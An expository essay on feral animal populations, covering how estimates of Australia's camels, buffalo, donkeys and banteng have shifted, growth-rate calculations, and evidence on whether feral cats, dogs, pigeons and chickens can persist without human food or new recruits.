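Estimates of Australia's camel population have changed so much that they have created the appearance of rises and falls that never happened. Short, Caughley and colleagues (1988), in *The distribution and relative abundance of camels in Australia*, estimated at least 43,000 camels. Edwards, Saalfeld and Clifford (2004), in *Population trend of feral camels in the Northern Territory, Australia*, used a 2001 aerial survey to estimate at least 80,533 in the Territory alone. They corrected for camels that observers overlooked but not for camels hidden from view. Using the proportions from an earlier survey, they estimated at least 300,000 nationally.

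*Distribution and abundance of the feral camel (Camelus dromedarius) in Australia* (Saalfeld and Edwards, 2010) estimated the 2008 population at about a million, and newspapers repeated this figure for years. According to Ninti One, the estimate was based on surveys flown between 2001 and 2008, which covered about 12% of the range. Researchers projected the older counts forward assuming growth of 10% a year, which gave 780,000, and then raised the total to allow for unsurveyed country. When they later remodelled the same data, the 2008 figure fell to about 600,000.

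The estimate of a million camels in 2008 is doubtful because reaching it from 300,000 in 2001 would require growth of about 19% a year. Pople and McLeod (2010), in *Demography of feral camels in central Australia*, found that camels in the Northern Territory were growing in number by 8% a year, close to the fastest rate their births and deaths allow. Reaching 600,000 would require about 10% a year. That is still a little high but much more believable, since the 2001 figure was a minimum and a larger starting population would have needed less growth.

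Revised figures suggest that the feral camel population rose from 600,000 in 2008 to about 750,000 in 2011, although UPI (2012) reported that drought and a government cull had cut it by a quarter, from a million to 750,000. By 2013 the estimate had fallen to about 300,000. Culling cannot account for all of that fall. The Australian Feral Camel Management Project removed 162,810 camels between 2009 and 2013, and subtracting all of them from 750,000 leaves about 587,000, before adding births.

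In *Measured reductions in the density of camels*, Lethbridge, Saalfeld and Edwards (2016) compared surveys from early and late in the project in three regions. In two of them, the fall in camel numbers roughly matched the number removed. In the Simpson Desert, the fall was much larger than the number removed, possibly because of drought. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from earlier overestimates.

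The aerial counts seem fairly sound. Ward (2007), in *Feral Camel Distribution and Abundance of the Warburton Central Ranges*, surveyed part of Western Australia by two methods, which gave similar densities. Estimates become less reliable when researchers extend such densities to land they have not flown over. The 2013 estimate used only that year's flights and extrapolated less, so it is the best of the national figures, though perhaps slightly low. It is also old, and at 8% growth a year with no removals, its 300,000 camels would have become more than 800,000 by 2026. BSS's *Camels find unlikely home in outback Australia* (2026) still gives a range of 300,000 to a million.

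Buffalo numbers have fallen since their peak. Aerial surveys in the mid-1980s found roughly 340,000 in the Top End, the tropical north of the Northern Territory. A campaign against brucellosis and tuberculosis then greatly reduced the population between 1985 and 1989, especially in western Arnhem Land, according to Gorman (2007). Territory NRM's *Buffalo numbers in the Top End* gives a 2019 estimate of 161,250, with 35,250 buffalo on 15,000 km² of floodplain and 126,000 in 210,000 km² of woodland. The woodland figures imply a density of 0.6 buffalo per km², but the same document gives the average there as about 0.9, which would raise the overall total to about 224,000. People still harvest the buffalo for export, and the University of Queensland's *Insights strengthen outlook for Australia’s buffalo industry* (2026) calls for better coordination in managing their numbers.

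The most often repeated estimate of Australia's feral donkey population, five million, looks far too high. Five million donkeys spread over an area as large as the camels' whole range would average 1.5 per km², a density more typical of good donkey habitat than of such a large area. Donkeys were certainly very numerous in the Kimberley, where shooters have removed several hundred thousand since the late 1970s.

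### From twenty banteng to eight thousand

Banteng are the easiest of the four for estimating long-term growth, because people released a known number in one place at one time. If a population grows from *N*₀ to *N* in *t* years, its average λ is (*N* ÷ *N*₀)^(1/*t*). For growth from 20 in 1849 to 8,000 in about 2005, that is

λ = (8,000 ÷ 20)^(1/156) = 400^(1/156) ≈ 1.039

or 3.9% a year, which doubles the herd about every 18 years. A final count of 10,000 would raise the rate only to 4.1%, so the answer does not depend much on the accuracy of the count. An estimate of about 1,500 in the 1960s lies close to the same curve.

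The buffalo population grew faster. It rose from 80 in 1849 to 340,000 in 1985, an average of 6.3% a year, although hide hunters shot large numbers from the 1880s to the 1950s.

The same calculation is less useful for camels, because nobody counted how many their owners set free. Working back from 600,000 camels in 2008, assuming growth of 8% a year, gives only about 1,500 in 1930. Owners released many more than that, so either growth was slower in the early decades or a large share of the freed animals died or were shot. South Australia passed a law in 1925 to make it easier to destroy stray camels.

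### Water, food and shade

Camels can lose about a quarter of their body weight in water and recover. They sweat less because their body temperature can rise by several degrees during the day, and they lose little water in their concentrated urine and dry dung. When plants are green, they may go for months without drinking. They also eat most of the plants available to them, including shrubs and trees that cattle can't reach.

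Camels still need large amounts of water in a hot drought. Ninti One reports that a camel can drink 200 litres a day in hot weather, about twice as much as a horse. Urrurru, a waterhole in central Australia, held about 989,000 litres in October 2012 and was almost dry by the end of January. Evaporation explained only about a tenth of the loss. Forty-five camels drinking 200 litres a day each could have taken the rest, though horses were drinking there too. Some camels then stood for more than 12 hours at small seepages in the sand, and many camels and horses in the district died.

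Saalfeld and Edwards (2008), in *Ecology of feral camels in Australia*, concluded that water was possibly the only resource limiting camels at the densities of the time. Camels can travel far enough to leave a failing waterhole for country where rain has fallen. Researchers fitted 25 camels with satellite collars in the Simpson Desert in August 2011. The animals walked less than 4 km on an average day, but one covered about 70 km in a day and one 557 km in a month.

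Donkeys depend more on water than camels do. They tolerate severe dehydration and can replace the lost water within minutes of reaching a trough, but in the hot season they usually have to drink every day or two. They can, however, live on coarse, dry grass. Like horses, they ferment plant fibre in the hindgut, so food passes through quickly and they can make up for poor quality by eating more. They also need less energy than a horse of the same weight. These traits suit them to the savannas of the Kimberley, where grass is plentiful but poor for much of the year and rivers and stock bores supply water.

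Water buffalo need wetter country because they have few sweat glands and dark, thinly haired skin, so they cool themselves in water or mud. Their broad hooves support them on soft ground. On the floodplains of the Top End, sedges and grasses stay green long after the surrounding woodland has dried out, and buffalo find food and wallows in the same place. They prefer these floodplains, where Territory NRM reports an average of 2.35 buffalo per km². In woodland, they concentrate around springs and creeks.

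Banteng shelter in monsoon forest, a dense, vine-rich forest that grows in patches across the wet–dry tropics, and feed on nearby coastal grassland and in open eucalypt woodland. The Cobourg Peninsula has all three habitats, and its hot climate and long dry season resemble those of parts of Bali and Java.

### Why banteng stayed near Port Essington

Gorman describes banteng as still restricted to the Cobourg Peninsula more than 150 years after their release there. Camels occupy 3.3 million km² of the interior. People caused much of the camels' spread by working thousands of them along routes across the deserts and then releasing them in many places, whereas banteng could spread only by leaving the peninsula on their own.

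Banteng move more slowly than camels, but this does not fully explain why they have not spread far beyond the Cobourg Peninsula. The neck that joins the peninsula to the mainland is less than 100 km from Port Essington, so even at a kilometre a year they would have moved well past it. Buffalo are a better comparison than camels because the British released them on the same peninsula. They spread across much of the Top End.

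Habitat may explain part of the difference between banteng and buffalo. South of the peninsula's neck, buffalo found large floodplains, whereas banteng would have found scattered forest patches separated by dry woodland. But banteng use woodland on the peninsula too, and the mainland woodland is not obviously worse. The landscape also doesn't seem to change sharply where the banteng stop, as it should if habitat were the whole reason.

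Another possible explanation is that competition with buffalo kept banteng on the peninsula. The disease campaign provided an accidental test when it removed most of the buffalo from neighbouring western Arnhem Land in the late 1980s. If buffalo had been keeping banteng out, banteng should have started moving in, but Gorman found them still restricted to the peninsula almost two decades later. This is evidence against competition as the main cause, though not decisive, because some buffalo remained and banteng numbers would only have doubled in that time.

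Hunting could stop a few pioneers more easily than it could reduce an established herd. Aboriginal people hunted in the region, and hide hunters worked the country around the neck for decades. A bull and three cows that crossed could have disappeared within a season without anyone recording it. People can also affect camel densities. In the 2008 estimates, land owned or leased by pastoralists had 0.15 camels per km² and Aboriginal land had 0.53, although pastoral land generally has more artificial water. Pastoralists shoot and muster camels, but their cattle also eat some of the same plants, so the difference can't be attributed to hunting alone.

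There is little evidence that disease confined the banteng. Domestic banteng are highly susceptible to malignant catarrhal fever, which they catch from sheep, but sheep have never been common in that part of the Territory. Low genetic diversity is not a good explanation either. The herd is badly inbred because it began with 20 animals, yet it still grew 400-fold.

Some banteng may have left the Cobourg Peninsula unnoticed. Gorman notes that banteng interbreed freely with European and zebu cattle. A lone bull that wandered into a mainland herd would have had crossbred calves, and after a few generations people would have taken his descendants for ordinary cattle. Genetic tests on feral cattle south of the peninsula's neck could show whether this happened.

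Banteng have probably not spread beyond the peninsula mainly because the herd started small and grew slowly. At 3.9% a year, there would have been about 140 banteng in 1899 and 930 in 1949. For the first century, therefore, the herd had plenty of room on the peninsula, few animals to colonise other areas and little reason to leave. This explanation becomes weaker with every decade in which thousands of banteng live there without spreading.

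### Dingoes, cougars and the survival of adults

Popular accounts often attribute the success of these animals to a lack of predators. UPI, for example, says camels have "few natural predators". Australia's largest native land predators died out tens of thousands of years ago. The remaining predators are dingoes, which can kill calves and foals but rarely healthy adults, and saltwater crocodiles, which take some buffalo and banteng near water.

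In Pople and McLeod's model, 96% of adult camels survived each year, and adult survival had to fall by 9% to stop the population growing. Managers would have to sterilise at least 70% of mature females to stop growth that way. Sterilising a female affects the growth rate much as killing all her calves would, so dingoes would have to kill roughly 70% of calves, on top of those that already die, to have the same effect.

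The simple growth equation gives nearly the same answer. With adult survival *s* at 0.96 and λ at 1.08, each adult female adds 0.12 young females to the population each year. Growth stops if that number falls to 0.04, a loss of two-thirds of the young that would otherwise have survived, or if adult survival falls to 0.88. Predators that take only calves can slow a camel population's growth considerably without reversing it.

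Some evidence conflicts with 96% survival. Researchers used tooth sections to age 219 camels culled in the Simpson Desert in 2010. Very few of the females were over ten, and the oldest was 17. With 96% survival and 8% growth, each age group should be about 11% smaller than the one a year younger, so about half of the females aged five or more should have been over ten. Drought or earlier culling, both of which Ninti One warns can distort such samples, may have removed the older animals. Either way, adult survival in that desert was probably lower for some years than the 96% used in the model.

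Feral donkeys in North America live with a more dangerous predator, the cougar. Even so, they have lived in the deserts of the south-western United States since the nineteenth century, and the US government still rounds them up because herds outgrow their range. Donkeys can evidently sustain feral populations on a continent with large predators.

Camels failed in the same part of North America. The US Army imported about 75 in the 1850s, and private dealers brought others. Some escaped or were turned loose, and people reported sightings into the early twentieth century, but no population lasted. Cougars may have killed some calves, but donkeys survived among the same cougars. A more likely reason is that the camels were far fewer, scattered over a huge area and often shot on sight. Australia had thousands of founders as well as fewer predators, so the camels' success there cannot show which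 of the two was necessary.

### Were competitors missing?

Australia once had plant-eating marsupials much larger than any kangaroo. The largest, *Diprotodon*, weighed more than two tonnes. They died out by about 40,000 years ago, and since then no native animal has browsed shrubs and trees from the ground as high as a camel can reach. On this view, camels and buffalo began eating food that had gone largely unused.

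The extinction of Australia's giant herbivores is a reasonable explanation for how camels can eat so well there, but a poor explanation of why some introductions succeed and others fail. Llamas, also pack animals, died out in Australia around 1900, although the giant herbivores had been gone just as long. Camels also had competitors, since sheep, cattle, horses and rabbits were already grazing much of inland Australia by the 1920s. Camels do best in deserts too dry for most livestock, so the ability to use country that competitors cannot may have mattered more than a general lack of competitors.

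Africa, which still has its giant herbivores, would be the natural comparison, but people own nearly all of its camels and donkeys, so there are few unmanaged herds to compare. The wild ancestors of all four animals lived among competitors and predators. Banteng and wild buffalo shared Asian forests with tigers, and African wild asses lived with lions and hyenas. The absence of such enemies probably raised growth rates in Australia, but it cannot explain why banteng did not spread when buffalo did, because it applied to both species.

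### Light breeding in a familiar climate

These four animals had undergone little selective breeding compared with modern dairy cattle and poultry. Dairy breeders use artificial insemination to spread the genes of a few chosen bulls through millions of cows, and a good Holstein gives more than 10,000 litres of milk a year. Poultry companies have bred meat chickens that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks. The camels and donkeys brought to Australia were working animals. Their owners wanted strength, endurance and a manageable temper, traits that help an animal survive in the wild or at least don't prevent it. Females gave birth and raised their young with little help.

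The buffalo were swamp buffalo, which Asian farmers use mainly to plough rice fields. Breeders in India and Italy have selected the other type, river buffalo, for milk. Banteng in Bali also pulled ploughs and supplied meat. Domestication has changed banteng less than it has changed most cattle, and domestic banteng still look much like small wild ones.

All four species came from hot places and went feral in hot places, where the seasons and vegetation were at least broadly familiar, so light breeding may not be what made them good colonists. Bomford, Darbyshire and Randall (2009), in *Determinants of establishment success for introduced exotic mammals*, found that mammals that established themselves had a closer climate match and more releases than those that failed, though they urge caution because the samples were small. Llamas had also undergone little modern breeding, but they came from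 the cool Andes in small numbers and failed to establish themselves.

Comparing the four Australian populations cannot separate the effects of selective breeding from those of climate, because none combines light selection with an unsuitable climate or intensive selection with a suitable one. A fairer test could compare similar numbers of dairy-bred river buffalo and swamp buffalo living without human help on the same Top End floodplain. Any lasting difference in calf survival or population growth rate (λ) would then be hard to attribute to climate.

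## Cats, dogs and pigeons that still live off people

Many ownerless cats, dogs and pigeons live on refuse, handouts and spilled grain, whereas buffalo and banteng in northern Australia find their own food. Abandoned pets also keep joining some of the cat, dog and pigeon populations. *Source Areas as a Key Factor Contributing to the Recovery Time* gives an estimate of 165 to 330 million feral pigeons worldwide. But even a large population may not last without the people who feed it.

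### A test for independence

A population would be independent if its λ stayed at or above 1 after all food from people, intentional or accidental, stopped and no new animals joined. A population swollen by refuse would first have to shrink to the size that other food can support, so λ would drop below 1 for the first few years even if the population could last. The test is whether the decline stops while there are still enough animals to breed.

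Food raises λ, whereas new arrivals can only hide a λ below 1 by replacing lost animals, as the escaped ewes did in the earlier sheep example. A population can therefore depend on people for food, for new arrivals or for both.

Canada has come close to testing whether a feral herd can survive without human help. Since 1961 it has banned people from feeding the horses on Sable Island, treating them or bringing in new ones, according to Gamborg and colleagues. The herd has survived. Nobody can cut off all human support in a whole city, so the evidence for cats, dogs and pigeons comes from places with few people, from cities that reduced feeding, and from counts of births and arrivals.

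### Cats in towns, on farms and in remote country

In *Enumerating a continental-scale threat*, Legge, Murphy and colleagues (2016) estimated the number of feral cats in Australia separately for natural land and for heavily modified land, meaning towns, rubbish dumps and intensive farms. For natural land, they collected density estimates from 91 sites and modelled how density varies with rainfall, temperature and other conditions.

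| Land | Area (km²) | Cats per km² | Total cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, long-term average | 7.63 million | 0.27 | 2.07 million |
| Natural, after dry periods | 7.63 million | 0.18 | 1.39 million |
| Natural, after wet periods | 7.63 million | 0.73 | 5.56 million |
| Heavily modified | 54,000 | 8.2, plus colonies | 0.7 million |

In an average year, about a quarter of the cats live on 0.7% of the land. The figure for modified land is the rougher one, combining about 440,000 solitary cats with about 270,000 in colonies. The colony estimate assumes that all 10,370 sites that could feed a colony have one, with an average of 26 cats each. *StrayCare Metro* reports estimates of up to 2 million unowned cats living around people.

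Cats are mostly solitary in natural areas, but they form groups where a small area offers a lot of food, such as at farms and dumps. The colonies in Legge and colleagues' sources had 3 to 81 members, and some food-rich sites held more than 500 cats per km². These cats eat refuse and handouts, along with mice and rats that often live on human food too.

Cats in remote country have to hunt small mammals, birds and reptiles. Rabbits helped them spread across Australia, according to *Response to Wolf et al*, and local cat numbers can change more than tenfold with rainfall, native prey and rabbit control. People introduced the rabbits, but the rabbits would remain if people stopped leaving food out.

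*Multistate matrix population model to assess the contributions and impacts* compiled published densities and found an average of about 47 cats per km² where cats lived close to people. Feral cats, mostly on islands, averaged about 8 per km², almost the same as solitary cats on modified land in Australia. But high density alone does not show that cats depend on people, because huge seabird colonies on some islands can feed as many cats as a suburb's refuse does.

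Strays from towns are also unlikely to sustain cat numbers in remote Australia. The estimated population on natural land is more than 4 million higher in wet periods than in dry ones. Even if all 0.7 million cats on modified land had moved there, they would have supplied only a sixth of that increase, so most of it must come from births. The size of the increase is uncertain because the wet-period estimate ranges from 2.5 to 10.9 million. But Legge and colleagues found no trend in density across studies dating back to the late 1970s, and a population with a long-term λ well below 1 would have declined over that time.

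Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, is a clearer case because only the staff of a weather station live there. They brought five cats in 1949, and by 1977 there were about 3,400, feeding mainly on burrowing seabirds. The population grew by an average of 26% a year (λ = 1.26), and the station could not have fed more than a few of the cats. On Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica, sealers had left cats behind by about 1820. Cats survived there until managers killed the last one in 2000, even though nobody lived on the island for long periods in between.

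### Why cats can still hunt

For most of cats' history with people, they were kept to kill mice and rats. A farmer had no reason to breed from poor hunters, and a cat that got only scraps and a little milk had to catch part of its own food. Cats also mostly chose their own mates until breeders began developing pedigree lines in the nineteenth century. Selection for hunting therefore never weakened as much as selection for abilities that human care made unnecessary.

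Cats also stalk small prey alone, so a single abandoned animal can feed itself. Kittens pounce and bite in play without being taught, and their mothers bring them dead and later live prey to practise on. Cats hunt even when they aren't hungry, which is why well-fed pets still kill birds. A pet that has never caught anything may starve before it learns to hunt well, but its kittens can grow up with more practice.

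Fast breeding lets a population absorb such losses. Female cats average two litters of four kittens a year, according to *Global Strategies for Population Management of Domestic Cats (Felis catus)*, and have more kittens when people feed them. If each female has four daughters a year and half of adults survive each year, the population holds steady when 12.5% of kittens reach breeding age. If poor food cuts breeding to one litter a year, 25% must reach that age.

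### A group of feral dogs in Abruzzo

Dogs seem to do much worse than cats without people. The most detailed evidence comes from the Abruzzo mountains in central Italy, where Boitani, Francisci and colleagues (1995, in Serpell's *The Domestic Dog*) followed one group from 1984 to 1987. They chose dogs that avoided people and that nobody deliberately fed or sheltered. They fitted nine adults with radio collars and recorded nearly 8,000 locations. All the dogs were medium or large crossbreeds.

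The group varied between 3 and 15 dogs. Its females produced 40 pups in 11 litters. Of these pups, 28 died within 70 days, nine more within 120 days and another within a year. Two lived longer, and only one of them bred. Most pups seem to have died when they began to leave the den at two or three months old. A fox killed three of them, but the researchers rarely found bodies and could not explain most of the deaths.

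Two features of domestic dogs probably contributed. Mothers reared their pups without help, whereas wolf fathers and other pack members bring food. Females came into heat about every seven months instead of once a year, as wolves do, so many litters were born in bad seasons. Boitani and Ciucci (1995), in *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves*, interpret such traits as effects of artificial selection that natural selection has not yet corrected.

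At one heat every 7.3 months and 3.6 pups per litter, each female would have about three daughters a year if half the pups were female. With 5% of pups surviving, that adds 0.15 to λ in the growth equation, so 85% of adults would have to survive each year to keep numbers steady. Poison bait killed seven adults in a group with only two breeding pairs, so people caused part of the failure, but 85% survival would be a lot to expect even without poison. Because the 5% estimate is based on only 40 pups, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, in which case 50% adult survival would be enough.

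While this was happening, two village dumps supplied the dogs with all they could eat, including slaughterhouse waste. The dogs visited one mostly at night, when people had left. At a quieter third dump, they arrived each morning just after the rubbish truck had gone. In more than three years, the researchers found no evidence that the dogs killed any livestock or wild animals. A few chases after hares and squirrels looked like play.

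Only three of the 11 adults were definitely born in the wild. The rest had been strays from the villages, which joined when a female was in heat, usually after one of the resident dogs had lost its partner. Boitani and Ciucci conclude that feral dogs cannot maintain their numbers by breeding alone, and depend indirectly on people for both food and new members.

A small flow of strays could maintain many such groups. Boitani, Francisci and Ciucci (2016), in *The ecology and behaviour of feral dogs*, cite an estimate of 800,000 free-roaming dogs in Italy, about 10% of them feral. If those 80,000 feral dogs would otherwise decline by 30% a year (λ = 0.7), they would need 24,000 recruits a year to hold steady, or about 3% of the other 720,000 dogs.

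### Other dog populations and the dingo

The Abruzzo group may have been unusually unsuccessful at raising pups. Only three of its 40 pups (8%) were alive at four months, compared with 33% and 34% in studies the chapter cites from Alabama and Arizona. In Alabama, 22% survived to one year. With the same three daughters per female, that rate would keep numbers steady even if only a third of adults survived each year. Although these studies also covered few litters, dogs in some places may come closer to sustaining themselves than Boitani and Ciucci's general conclusion suggests.

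Street dogs in India probably depend on people more for food than for new dogs to replace those that die. Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016), in *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, tracked 364 pups from 95 litters in West Bengal and found that about 19% reached seven months. People caused 63% of the losses, through beatings, poison, traffic and taking pups away. The study counted the pups that people took as deaths, although some became pets. If a female has one litter of four a year, the population holds steady when about 62% of adults survive each year, which is plausible. But even a population that replaces its own losses would still depend on people, because the dogs live on refuse, carcasses and food they beg for.

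In other towns, newcomers seem to matter more. *Population dynamics of free-roaming dogs in two European regions* covers Pescara, a coastal city in Abruzzo, and Lviv in Ukraine. Each month, both populations lost 7% of their dogs through death or departure, enough to remove 58% of the original dogs within a year, and gained 5 to 6%. Few of the dogs were juveniles, so many of the newcomers had probably been abandoned or had wandered in.

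The dingo shows that dogs can become fully independent of people. People brought dogs to Australia about 3,300 years ago, and Göttert and Perry describe the dingo as fully wild. Dingoes breed once a year, help one another raise pups, and hunt prey from lizards and rabbits to kangaroos. Some also eat at rubbish tips, but dingoes live across large areas that have none. Their success does not show that abandoned pets could do the same, because dingoes have had more than a thousand generations to adapt and their ancestors had not been through modern breeding.

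Easy prey may let newer feral dogs survive without refuse. Göttert and Perry list a small feral population in the Galápagos, dating from the 1930s, that did great harm to native animals. On Isabela Island, feral dogs lived largely on marine iguanas, which had evolved without such predators and were easy to catch. Abruzzo had few wild prey that were both large and common, and two wolf packs also hunted there. The Abruzzo dogs' failure to hunt may therefore reflect these conditions and the nearby dumps as well as any loss of skill.

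### Pigeons in cities that cut feeding

Killing pigeons seldom reduces their numbers for long. Basel, in Switzerland, killed about 100,000 between 1961 and 1985 without lowering its population of roughly 20,000, according to the campaign group Animal Aid's *The case for the humane control of pigeons*. By the formula used for pig culls, killing a fifth of the population every year would hold numbers steady if λ was 1.25 without culling. A lower λ would be enough if pigeons also arrived from outside the city. Pigeons can breed at six months old and throughout the year, so they replace losses quickly while food lasts.

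In 1988 Basel began a campaign urging people not to feed pigeons. It also set up lofts where staff could remove eggs. *Screening of Healthy Feral Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* reports that numbers fell from about 20,000 to 10,000 in 50 months, an annual λ of about 0.85. It attributes this partly to a feeding ban, but Swissinfo's *Coo d'état* dates the legal ban to July 2020. Because the city also removed eggs, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from less food.

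Barcelona tried public education for a year, and people gave pigeons significantly less food. *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons* (2016) reports a 40% fall in pigeon density in the experimental areas. This is better evidence that food matters, though some of the birds may have moved to other parts of the city.

In Tierschutz beider Basel's *Tauben in der Stadt* (2016), the biologist Daniel Haag-Wackernagel describes an elderly man in Basel who, with a friend, put out up to 40 kg of grain a day, enough for about 1,330 pigeons at 30 g each. Several pigeons starved in the weeks after the man died in 2006. If only several died, most of the others must have found food elsewhere.

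Haag-Wackernagel believes that only small populations could survive without deliberate feeding, and that many cities would have no pigeons without food from people. *Pigeons Switzerland*, from the campaign site Wild beim Wild, objects that pigeons keep breeding when food is short, so a feeding ban works by starving them. How a ban works matters a great deal for the birds' welfare but less for the test, because λ falls whether pigeons lay fewer eggs or more chicks and adults die.

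No city has removed all the food. Basel's police had issued only eight fines under the ban on feeding pigeons by August 2024, according to Bluewin's *Only eight fines issued so far for feeding pigeons in Basel* (2024), and the cantonal government admitted that people still fed pigeons very often. Campaigners wanted to halve the population to between 3,000 and 4,000, which implies that 6,000 to 8,000 remained. Their survival shows that pigeons can live on less food from people, but not that they could live without it.

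Pigeons can also feed outside the city. *Spatio-temporal use of the urban habitat by feral pigeons (Columba livia)* (Rose, Nagel and Haag-Wackernagel, 2006) reports that Basel's birds had partly kept their wild ancestors' habit of flying out to farmland to feed. In Zurich, a gamekeeper saw pigeons range into the countryside when pandemic lockdowns left fewer scraps in the streets. But grain spilled in fields is still human food. A strict test of the pigeons' dependence on people would leave them only wild seeds and other natural food, and would probably reduce their numbers much further.

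### Buildings in place of cliffs

Feral pigeons descend from the rock dove, which nests in caves and on cliff ledges, often by the sea. *Effectiveness of Gel Repellents on Feral Pigeons* notes that house fronts, churches and statues now give them places to roost, nest and keep watch. They especially like sheltered, dim places such as attics and empty buildings, which resemble caves. Buildings let pigeons live in flat country without cliffs and nest close to food.

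Nesting on buildings is a weaker form of dependence than living on refuse. Many buildings would stand for decades after people left, and an abandoned one may suit pigeons better than one whose owner puts up netting. Feral pigeons also nest on cliffs in some places. Most city flocks would therefore run out of food long before they ran out of ledges.

### A scale of dependence

The two parts of the test give a scale with four levels. An *independent* population already lives without human food or recruits. A *subsidised* one would shrink without human food but then hold steady. A *food-dependent* one can replace its losses only while people feed it. A *recruit-dependent* one declines even with human food unless new animals join.

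| Population | Place on the scale | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable Island horses | Independent | No feeding or new horses since 1961 | Strong |
| Marion Island cats, 1949–77 | Independent | Growth from 5 to about 3,400 on seabirds | Strong |
| Cats in remote Australia | Independent | Large increases after rain, no long-term decline | Strong |
| Dingoes | Independent | Thousands of years of hunting and breeding in the wild | Strong |
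| Cats in Australian towns and dumps | Probably subsidised | Cats live at lower densities in nearby natural land | Moderate |
| Basel's pigeons | Subsidised or food-dependent | Numbers halved as feeding fell, but food never ran out | Weak |
| West Bengal's street dogs | Probably food-dependent | About 19% of pups reach seven months; diet of refuse and handouts | Moderate |
| Abruzzo's feral dogs | Recruit-dependent | Two of 40 pups lived past a year despite ample food | Moderate; one group |

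The scale ranks populations, so the same species can appear at different levels. Cats in an Australian town could probably survive without refuse, but in far smaller numbers. If the modified land held only as many cats per km² as natural land does, it would have about 15,000 cats instead of 700,000. Better evidence, such as a count of flocks with no access to towns or farmland, could change where Basel's pigeons are placed on the scale.

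A large population can be less independent than a small one because its size mainly reflects how much food is available now, while independence depends on λ without food from people. Suppose a city has 10,000 pigeons whose λ would be 0.7 without that food, and a remote island has 200 goats with a λ of 1.03. If the pigeons lost the food they get from people, the goats would outnumber them after about ten years. After 20 years there would be about 360 goats and eight pigeons.

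A city's animals may also lose their food all at once, when a dump closes or the person feeding them dies. Pigeons as a species are safer than any single flock, because thousands of cities are unlikely to stop supplying food at the same time. One disease or a run of bad winters could wipe out a small, remote population such as the feral cattle on Swona, even though those cattle don't need people to supply hay or new animals.

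## Chickens and other poultry

Well over 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, roughly a hundred for every feral pigeon, but they have founded few lasting feral populations. Most of these are on warm islands and in warm towns.

Most chickens have no chance to go feral. Producers slaughter meat birds at about six weeks, months before they could breed, and egg farms keep hens without cocks. If laying hens escaped, the share that found a mate (*m* in the growth equation) would usually be zero. The birds that could found a population come mainly from villages, back gardens and hatcheries, so the introduction effort is much smaller than the world total suggests.

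Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) note in *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* that researchers have seldom measured the fitness of domesticated animals in the wild, though people commonly assume that breeding has left the animals unfit for life outdoors. People also assume this about chickens.

### Colour, weight and broodiness

Chickens descend from the red junglefowl of southern Asia, whose brown hens are hard to see on the nest. Most commercial laying breeds are white or reddish brown, and most meat breeds are white. A white hen is much easier for a predator to find during the three weeks she sits still on her eggs.

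Domestic birds are also heavier. *Signals of selection and ancestry in independently feral Gallus gallus populations* (Gering, Johnsson and colleagues, 2024) compared adults from two feral populations with junglefowl and White Leghorns, a laying breed.

| Population | Average male (g) | Average female (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Red junglefowl | 1,119 | 799 |
| Feral, Kauai | 1,106 | 834 |
| Feral, Bermuda | 1,153 | 799 |
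| White Leghorn | 1,900 | 1,629 |

A Leghorn hen weighs twice as much as a junglefowl hen, which makes take-off harder. Leghorns are light for a farm breed and can usually still flap up into a tree to sleep, but the heaviest breeds have to sleep on the ground, within reach of cats and foxes.

The most serious loss is broodiness, a hen's urge to sit on her eggs until they hatch. A broody hen stops laying, so egg producers bred from hens that seldom went broody. Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016), in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, point out that without broodiness no eggs would hatch in the wild.

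Suppose half of all hens survive each year, a broody hen hatches eight chicks a year, half of them female, and a quarter of chicks live to breed. If a share *b* of hens goes broody, the population's yearly growth factor, λ, is 0.5 + *b* × 4 × 0.25, or 0.5 + *b*. At least half the hens must therefore go broody to keep numbers steady. These values are illustrative, but the chick losses are not extreme. Village hens in Africa and Asia that scavenge for food and rear their own young commonly lose half or more of their chicks within two months.

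A flock with few broody hens can still recover if daughters inherit the behaviour. In a simplified example, ten of 100 hens are broody and every daughter broods as her mother did. The other 90 leave no young and halve in number each year, while the broody line grows by 50% a year. The flock falls to 45 hens by the second year and passes 100 again by the sixth, when nearly all its hens brood. A flock of 20 would start with only two broody hens and could easily lose both by chance. Johnsson and colleagues refer to four regions of the genome that affect broodiness in crosses between junglefowl and laying hens, so real inheritance is less simple and the behaviour would spread more slowly.

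### Where Kauai's chickens came from

Kauai, in Hawaii, has the best-studied feral chickens. Polynesian settlers brought the first fowl by about 1200. Most accounts call these birds junglefowl, but the settlers may already have partly domesticated them. European and American breeds arrived from the late eighteenth century onward.

The two stocks probably began interbreeding early. In 1891 the collectors Henry Palmer and George Munro shot at least 14 fowl on Kauai, five of which survive as museum skins. *Palmer’s chickens on Kaua‘i, Hawaiian Islands* (Van der Vliet and Jansen, 2025) matched the skins to Munro's diary and found that the four males differed considerably in colour. An earlier study of the same skins had concluded that the birds were already mixed with domestic chickens.

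In *Mixed Ancestry and Admixture in Kauai's Feral Chickens* (2015), Gering, Johnsson and colleagues sequenced 23 modern birds. Twenty carried a type of mitochondrial DNA common in European breeds. The other three carried an Asian and Pacific type almost identical to that in bones from Kauai that predate European contact. These three birds' maternal lines may have survived on the island since Polynesian times, or may come from 857 Pacific junglefowl that the authorities released there in 1939.

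The birds' crows also suggest a mixture. A junglefowl cock cuts short the last note of his crow, while a domestic cock draws it out. On Kauai, birds with white feathers or yellow legs, which are domestic traits, crowed like domestic cocks, and birds that looked like junglefowl crowed like junglefowl. The result for the domestic-looking birds comes largely from four individuals.

*Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens* (Martin Cerezo, López and colleagues, 2023) dates the mixing of junglefowl and domestic birds to about 1981, with a range of 1976 to 1995. This fits a local account that Hurricane Iwa in 1982 and Hurricane Iniki in 1992 smashed the island's coops and freed nearly all its chickens. But the method measures time in generations, and the researchers converted its result of about 68 generations to years by assuming six months for each. Chickens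 can breed at about that age, but the average parent is older. At one year per generation, the same result would give a date of about 1945, soon after the junglefowl releases. The DNA evidence therefore supports the hurricane account less strongly than the close match of dates suggests.

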